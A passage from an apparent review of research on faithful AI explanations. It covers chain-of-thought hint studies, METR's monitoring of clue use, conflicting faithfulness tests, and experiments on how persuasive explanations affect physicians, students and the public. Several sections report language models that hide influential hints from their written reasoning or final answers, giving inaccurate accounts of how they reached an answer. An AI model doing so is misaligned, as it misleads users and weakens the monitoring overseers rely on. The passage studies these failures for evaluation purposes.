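Cheah and colleagues used balanced sets of this kind to train two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models earned a reward when they mentioned an influential detail or left out a harmless one. One set of insertions used random words, and the other used suggestions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Correlations that had been near zero rose to these levels:

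| Inserted detail | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Suggested answer | 0.664 | 0.607 |

On datasets the models had not been trained on, the correlation reached 0.691. The explanations became shorter, and the higher scores did not come from copying more of the question. Training on one type of insertion helped little with the other. The best transfer result was 0.178, when Llama was trained on random words and tested on suggested answers. A model that has learned to mention a teacher's influence may therefore still leave out other influences.

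The paper gives the same figures (0.664, 0.607 and 0.691) for these results and for a separate experiment, in which the models learned only to predict whether a detail had changed their answer. One set may be a copying error, so the random-word figures are safer to rely on. In the separate experiment, the models learned to detect influential details but still did not mention them in their explanations.

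The training labels could also become outdated, because the researchers recorded before training which insertions changed each model's answers and did not update the labels as the model changed. An explanation could then earn a reward for mentioning a detail that no longer affected the answer. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use the model's answers from before or after training.

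### Hints that reasoning models leave out

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted hints in questions, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)", and checked whether the working mentioned them. When the model switched to the hinted answer, its working often did not mention the hint.

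Zaman and Srivastava (2025) got the same kind of result with three small instruction-tuned models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. For every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80 percent of the written reasoning left out a hint that had changed the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against assuming that such text shows what happens inside a model, and estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using written reasoning made this assumption.

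Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 reasoning models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8 percent of cases, neither the working nor the final answer acknowledged the hint. The final answer failed to acknowledge it in more than half of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives an extreme example in GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93 percent of its working but in none of its answers. Many products show users only the answer, so evaluators should test the text that users will read.

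The hint experiments have drawn two main replies. Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out a hint can make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful, since any short account of a model's computation has to omit things. They generated many explanations for each question and checked whether any mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, one model produced at least one such explanation nearly 90 percent of the time. The other two models stayed below 50 percent, and extra attempts barely helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or in a visual marker. The result shows that a model can sometimes disclose the hint, but a user who reads only one explanation may not see it mentioned. By the test used here for missing steps, a hint that changed the answer is a step that mattered.

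METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a different reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were so complicated that the models could not use them without written working. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed how it worked out the clue nor mentioned using it. A separate model that read only the problem and the response detected the use of a clue 99.3 percent of the time, with false alarms in about 4 percent of honest solutions.

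METR's standard suits someone who monitors a model for hidden behaviour, but it is too lenient for an explanation to a learner. In one of METR's invented examples, a model writes that it saw the calculation in a dream, then carries out the steps from the clue. This meets the standard because the steps are there, but a student would get a false account of where they came from.

Mayne and colleagues regard hint tests as less useful for newer models, which follow planted hints less often. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that all 30 models it tested still sometimes followed wrong hints. It also found that models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, so an evaluator who plants only wrong hints may overestimate how faithful a model's explanations are. Many of the newest models reveal only a summary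 of their reasoning, so for them the test measures whether the summary discloses the hint.

### Where the tests disagree

An explanation often passes one test of faithfulness and fails another. Zaman and Srivastava applied two other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In the other, they trained the model to forget the content of one step at a time, then checked its answer. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed one of these other tests. Llama-3.2-3B did well on the forgetting test, while Gemma-3-4B did better on the replacement test.

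The forgetting test is the closest equivalent to deleting a rule, and it shares the weakness that if two steps are each enough to produce the answer, removing only one doesn't change the answer. The test is also less precise than deletion, because nobody can confirm that the training removed exactly one piece of knowledge.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared two measures of faithfulness and found that they conflicted on about half of explanations. Part of this conflict arises because, for one measure, the researchers labelled the top quarter of scores faithful, whatever those scores were. If the other measure labelled 75 percent of explanations faithful, the two would have to disagree on at least half.

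The tests still disagree when researchers train models to do well on one of them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models on tests that corrupt the written reasoning in different ways, such as by inserting a mistake or cutting it short. Training on one test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. In the remaining comparisons, roughly a third of the total, a model got better at one test of faithfulness without improving on another.

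Studies also disagree about whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger ones were more faithful on every measure. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, then checks whether the answer changes. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend among small models but no clear one among the leading commercial models.

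The same test can produce different scores depending on how the responses are marked. *Lie to Me* reports that overall faithfulness was 69.7 percent when a language model judged whether the text acknowledged a hint, and 82.6 percent with a different automatic method. An evaluator should check a sample of these judgments by hand before comparing two products.

### Why passing a test is not proof

An explanation can mention the right detail and still misdescribe how it affected the answer. Suppose Jordan's secrecy changed the answer only because the model associates the word with wrongdoing, but the explanation gives a careful argument about Jordan's motives. The correlation test would still count the mention as a success.

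Tests that detect an influence only when the answer changes also miss influences that reinforce the answer. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* that such tests lose information when the answer stays the same. If a professor's hint points to the answer the model already favoured, the model may rely on the hint without changing its answer. The two MYCIN rules posed the same problem, and part of the remedy is the same. An older version of the correlation test measures how far the model's probabilities shift, even when its top answer does not change. This requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

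The choice of test questions can also make a model's explanations look more faithful than they are. Siegel and colleagues used common-sense questions, where an accurate model's real reasons are usually ones that people would approve of. They warn that such tests could overestimate faithfulness when the real reason is one people would disapprove of, such as a bias. Evaluators of systems that affect patients or students should include cases where the likely hidden reason is of this kind, for example by changing a patient's sex or a student's name.

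The choice of test depends mainly on how much of the system's reasoning the evaluator can inspect:

| System | Tests to use | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with a log and template wording | Replay the explanation, change cited and uncited facts, edit a rule | Whether the rules are right, and how program code made its decisions |
| Rules whose certainties combine | Remove and restore the supporting rules in every combination, and record the certainties | Whether the numbers have a sound basis |
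| Program generated from stored reasons, such as XPLAIN | Edit the stored knowledge, regenerate the program, and check that its behaviour and explanations both change | Later changes to the code by hand |
| Separate explainer that rebuilds the reasons | Change each cited fact in the original program, then the uncited facts it can use | Cases the evaluator did not try |
| Tutor that matches steps to rules | Change the student's entry, edit a buggy rule | Whether the student really made that mistake |
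| Trained student model with ranked inputs | Remove the top inputs, retrain, and compare with random removals | The reasons for one student's prediction |
| Language model that words a recorded trace | Turn the text back into steps and compare them with the trace, then test the rule engine as above | Mistakes by the program that reads the text |
| Language model that explains its own answer | Prediction test on local cases with an outside explainer for comparison, balanced insertions, and both right and wrong hints | How the model computed the answer |

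## Checking what explanations do to users and learners

Tests on a program can show that its explanations are faithful, but not that anyone reads them, understands them or makes better decisions because of them. Researchers have studied these effects in physicians, auditors, school pupils and members of the public. Many of their experiments measure whether people accept a system's advice, but greater acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is right.

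### What physicians asked for

The MYCIN group's claim that physicians wanted explanation above all else rests on a survey. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, report answers from 146 physicians, although the group's later summary gives the number as 200. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 taught at Stanford or practised nearby, and were the 41 percent who replied out of 149. All of them rated 15 possible requirements for a consultation program on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). These are six of the 15:

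| Requirement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

The physicians were willing to use a program that was sometimes wrong if it explained itself. That makes sense if the explanation helps them notice the errors. But the survey recorded only what they wanted, and 46 percent of them had no experience with computers, so it cannot show how often they would have read an explanation or what they would have done with it.

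The questionnaire also had no question about whether an explanation had to describe the program's actual reasoning. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that systems justify their advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", which an explanation can be even if it does not match that reasoning.

### Why justifications persuade

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared three kinds of explanation: a trace, a justification and an account of the system's strategy. Twenty practising auditors evaluated a simulated expert system's conclusions with these explanations. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their beliefs the most.

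A likely reason is that a justification completes the argument. In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, a claim rests on data, a general principle that connects the data to the claim, and backing for that principle. For MYCIN's steroids rule, the trace supplies the patient's data and the rule, and the justification adds the backing, which is that steroids weaken immunity. *Explanations from intelligent systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) reviewed the research and concluded that explanations that follow this model should be more persuasive and lead to greater trust.

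Builders who want users to accept the advice will therefore put the most work into justifications, the part of an explanation that is hardest to tie to the program. A program can produce a trace from its own log, but its justifications come from somewhere else unless it was generated from stored reasons, as XPLAIN's advisor was. Ye and Johnson expected their result to hold in other fields where important decisions are hard to check. Users in those fields are also the least likely to find out that a persuasive justification was false.

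The wording of an explanation can also persuade users. In *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) gave 116 business students 30 graphs, each with a computer forecast and an explanation, and asked for the students' own final forecasts. Everyone saw the same computer forecasts, but the explanations were long or short and sounded confident or unsure. Students stayed closer to the computer's predicted range when the explanation was long or confident, even though neither feature made the computer's forecast more accurate.

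Questionnaires may not separate these effects. In *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a thesis on how systems present explanations, justifications influenced users' ratings of the system's ease of use even though they did not affect how easy it was to use. A high rating for an explanation may likewise reflect a general liking for the system.

### When people open an explanation

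Gregor and Benbasat found that people want an explanation when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, or when they need a particular piece of knowledge to solve a problem. They are unlikely to use an explanation that takes too much effort to get, and according to the same thesis, even a single keystroke may put them off. *Are Explanations Always Important?*, which includes interviews with 21 people about low-cost interactive systems, also reports that the perceived effort of viewing an explanation matters, and that people can sometimes understand a system without one. Some students in Conati and colleagues' study never opened an explanation.

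*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Alam with a simulated diagnosis system. Explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis.

A "why?" button is therefore a weak safeguard against errors that look normal. The system should automatically show any condition that could reverse its conclusion.

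### Explanations with nothing in them

If people respond mainly to the presence of a reason, the content may hardly matter. The usual evidence for this is an experiment at a photocopier in a New York university library, which Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) describe in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. The last column combines the two:

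| Reason given | Agreed to small favour | Agreed to large favour | Agreed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 | 24% of 25 | 37.5% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 | 50% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 | 62.5% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Popular accounts often leave out the second result and conclude that any reason will do.

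The samples are also too small to support strong conclusions. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the empty reason raised overall agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985) reports a partial replication in which the content of the reason mattered. Among 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter's reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling really sick. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result.

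Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four out of ten in the group given empty explanations and four out of ten in the group given real ones. Trust ratings were also similar in the two groups given explanations, and mostly higher than in the group without them.

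With ten people per group, the difference between none and four could be chance (p = 0.09, calculated from these counts). The "empty" explanation also had some content, since it promised that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

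A study of school pupils did not find the effect. Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, had 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 solve five exercises on Wiski, a mathematics platform that recommends what to do next. Twelve read a real explanation of each recommendation, 12 read only that Wiski's algorithm had calculated it, and 13 got no explanation. Pupils who read real explanations scored higher on a combined measure of trust than either of the other groups. Those two groups did not differ significantly from each other, though a study this small could easily miss a difference. When pupils were asked directly about trust, even the real explanations made no significant difference.

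Even the real explanation was slightly inaccurate. Pupils read that their level matched that of the exercise, but Wiski targets exercises rated about 50 points above the pupil, to make them a little challenging. It then recommends the ones it predicts the pupil will solve in the fewest attempts. The pupils who read this explanation rated Wiski as more transparent, and they could not have detected the discrepancy from anything on the screen.

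### When the advice is wrong

Several recent experiments include wrong advice, so they can test whether explanations help people judge advice or only persuade them to follow it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent (p = 0.007). The share who overrode wrong advice and got the right answer was 40.0 percent without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, not a significant difference. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that explanations helped people recognise wrong advice.

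The net effect depends on how often the system is right. If it is right 80 percent of the time, correct decisions rise by 0.8 × 4.7 − 0.2 × 2.3 = 3.3 percentage points overall, based on these figures. The gain disappears if the system is right only a third of the time. An average can also hide serious errors, because one wrong prescription may do more harm than several correct ones do good.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations did not improve average accuracy. People who saw only an AI's predictions already relied more on accurate predictions than on inaccurate ones. Persuasive explanations raised reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones, and fewer people who read them did better than the AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations were the most convincing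 type for people new to AI, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Experience with AI may help a little. Among people with AI experience who saw text explanations, 51.1 percent changed a wrong answer when the AI was right, and 36.9 percent changed their answer when the AI was wrong.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested whether a different kind of explanation helps people catch mistakes. High-school graduates judged a language model's answers to eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, four of which the model had got wrong. They earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

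| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Only the one-sided arguments increased acceptance of wrong answers, and the increase was small. This finding is weaker than the abstract's claim that written reasoning raises acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest with arguments for and against, 7.3 points lower than with no explanation. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the standard error of that difference is around 7 points. Giving arguments for and against is promising but needs a larger trial.

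### Whether readers notice a flawed explanation

The same participants also rated whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 percent of the one-sided arguments and 56.5 percent of the written reasoning. The arguments scored higher even though a different model wrote them after the first model had finished, with no access to the process that produced the answer. The written reasoning came from the model that gave the answer, though it may not have been faithful either.

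Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted specific faults in explanations. Each of 800 people saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's moral judgment with its reasoning. The researchers left the reasoning intact, removed a step, added a contradiction, or added an invented detail. They then asked directly whether it contained an error:

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
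|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Since 15.5 percent reported an error where there was none, some of the other reports were probably guesses too. Correcting for that false-alarm rate suggests that about 28 percent of people really noticed the missing step and about 60 percent noticed the invented detail. A confident tone reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39 percent compared with a neutral one, but did not change trust. The 39 percent figure includes responses to the intact reasoning, so part of the reduction may be fewer false alarms.

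These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the readers were asked to look for errors and could check each invented detail against the picture. A physician who reads that a program considered the patient's immunity can't make a similar check unless the program shows its trace.

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, found that people trusted a language model's responses about equally whatever type of explanation came with them, but that false explanations reduced trust when people ranked several responses side by side. Physicians and pupils usually see only one response, so they can't make this comparison.

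### When a learner gets a wrong explanation

For learners, a false statement about the subject and a false account of the tutor's reasoning are different problems. Suppose a child answers 35 to 52 − 27, and the tutor prints one of two messages:

| Message | How the tutor came to print it | True of subtraction? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7 is bigger than 2, so you need to borrow." | It matched 35 to the bug of taking the smaller digit from the larger | Yes | Yes |
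| The same | It compared 35 with a stored answer, and a language model supplied the reason | Yes | No |
| "When the top digit is too small, write 0." | Its own rules contain this mistake | No | Yes |
| The same | Its rules are correct, but a language model added the advice | No | No |

A child who follows the second message gets 30, and can discover that this is wrong by adding 27 and getting 57. A teacher or textbook could also correct the error. But the child cannot tell whether the first message came from a matched rule or a language model, because the words are identical. The source matters if the child disputes the mark or a teacher uses the message as a record of what the child got wrong.

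In their study of exam feedback, Herklotz and colleagues give examples of content errors, some easier to notice than others. In one, the language model added birds and fish to a table about dogs and cats, which a student would probably spot. Herklotz and colleagues were more worried about convincing but wrong explanations of statistical ideas, which they thought could teach students false concepts without anyone noticing. They also suggested that students might learn from an error they recognise, because they would spend longer on the question. They did not test either idea by measuring what students learned.

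Knowing the subject seems to give people some protection against accepting wrong answers. In the experiment with exam problems, participants first said whether they could solve each one. When they said they knew the answer, 21 to 33 percent of the model's answers they accepted were wrong, depending on the group. When they said they could not solve the problem, 44 to 54 percent were wrong. Participants who said they knew the answer also had to write it down before they saw the model's, which gave them something to compare. The comparison relies on participants' own estimates of their knowledge, so it does not prove that teaching someone more would protect them to the same extent.

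There is weak evidence that explanations can also unsettle people who know the material. Participants who said they knew the answer judged the model correctly 80.0 percent of the time with no explanation, but only 61.5 percent of the time with arguments for and against. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) compared students' answers to multiple-choice questions over two attempts. It suggests that output from GPT-4o may lower the scores of students with more prior knowledge by making them less certain. The first result comes from small subgroups. In the second study, group sizes varied because some students did not finish, and about 80 percent of the students in two of the groups had the same score both times.

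Trust can also hurt a learner. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined people searching for information with a chatbot. Those who trusted the chatbot more did better when its first answer was right and worse when that answer was wrong. A tutor that uses explanations to build trust could make its mistakes harder for students to catch, though searching for a fact differs from studying a subject over weeks.

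*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in which human experts supervised the messages of LearnLM, a language model for teaching. Students resolved their misconceptions in 94.9 percent of cases with a human tutor and 86.8 percent with pre-written hints, and LearnLM did about as well as the human tutors. Only 5 of the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted contained errors, so the trial provides little evidence of how wrong explanations affect students.

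To test directly how explanations affect learners, researchers could have a tutor occasionally give a wrong explanation to randomly chosen students while teaching a topic. They would record who objects, test all the students later without the tutor, and then correct the error. To test separately whether unfaithfulness affects learning, they could give some students an explanation that is true but doesn't reflect how the tutor reached its conclusion. Unfaithfulness would probably matter little for the current exercise and more for students' ability to predict how the tutor will judge their next answer, but this is a conjecture.

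### Choices for builders and buyers

A program should present the evidence against its conclusion as well as the evidence for it. The experimental support for this is still modest, but a rule-based system can do it faithfully and with little extra work. MYCIN kept separate totals for and against each conclusion, so it could have listed the rules behind both. A language model's opposing arguments may be as invented as its supporting ones, and they could confuse someone who already knows the answer.

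Many people will not open an explanation, so the program should show a short reason automatically and keep the full trace for those who ask.

Links to sources can help when a claim can be checked. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a review of this research, cites work by Kim and colleagues in which sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers, while explanations made them rely on the model more. Both sources and explanations made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which is a drawback for a tutor because students' questions are often the best evidence of what they have misunderstood.

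*Is That Clear?* also reports that measures that make people stop and think can reduce their reliance on wrong advice, although people like these measures less. A hospital that chose between two systems by surveying its physicians might therefore reject the one that prevented more errors. Mueller and colleagues argue that a good explanation should raise trust only where the system deserves it and lower trust elsewhere.

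A trial should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. One group should see no explanation and another an explanation with no real content, so that the evaluator can tell whether the content matters. A third group could see a plausible explanation that does not match the trace of the system's reasoning. If that group accepts the advice as readily as people who read the faithful explanation, users' approval is not evidence of faithfulness. For a tutor, the main measure should be how well students solve new problems once its help has ended, because trust can rise without a significant gain in learning, as it did among Conati and colleagues' students.
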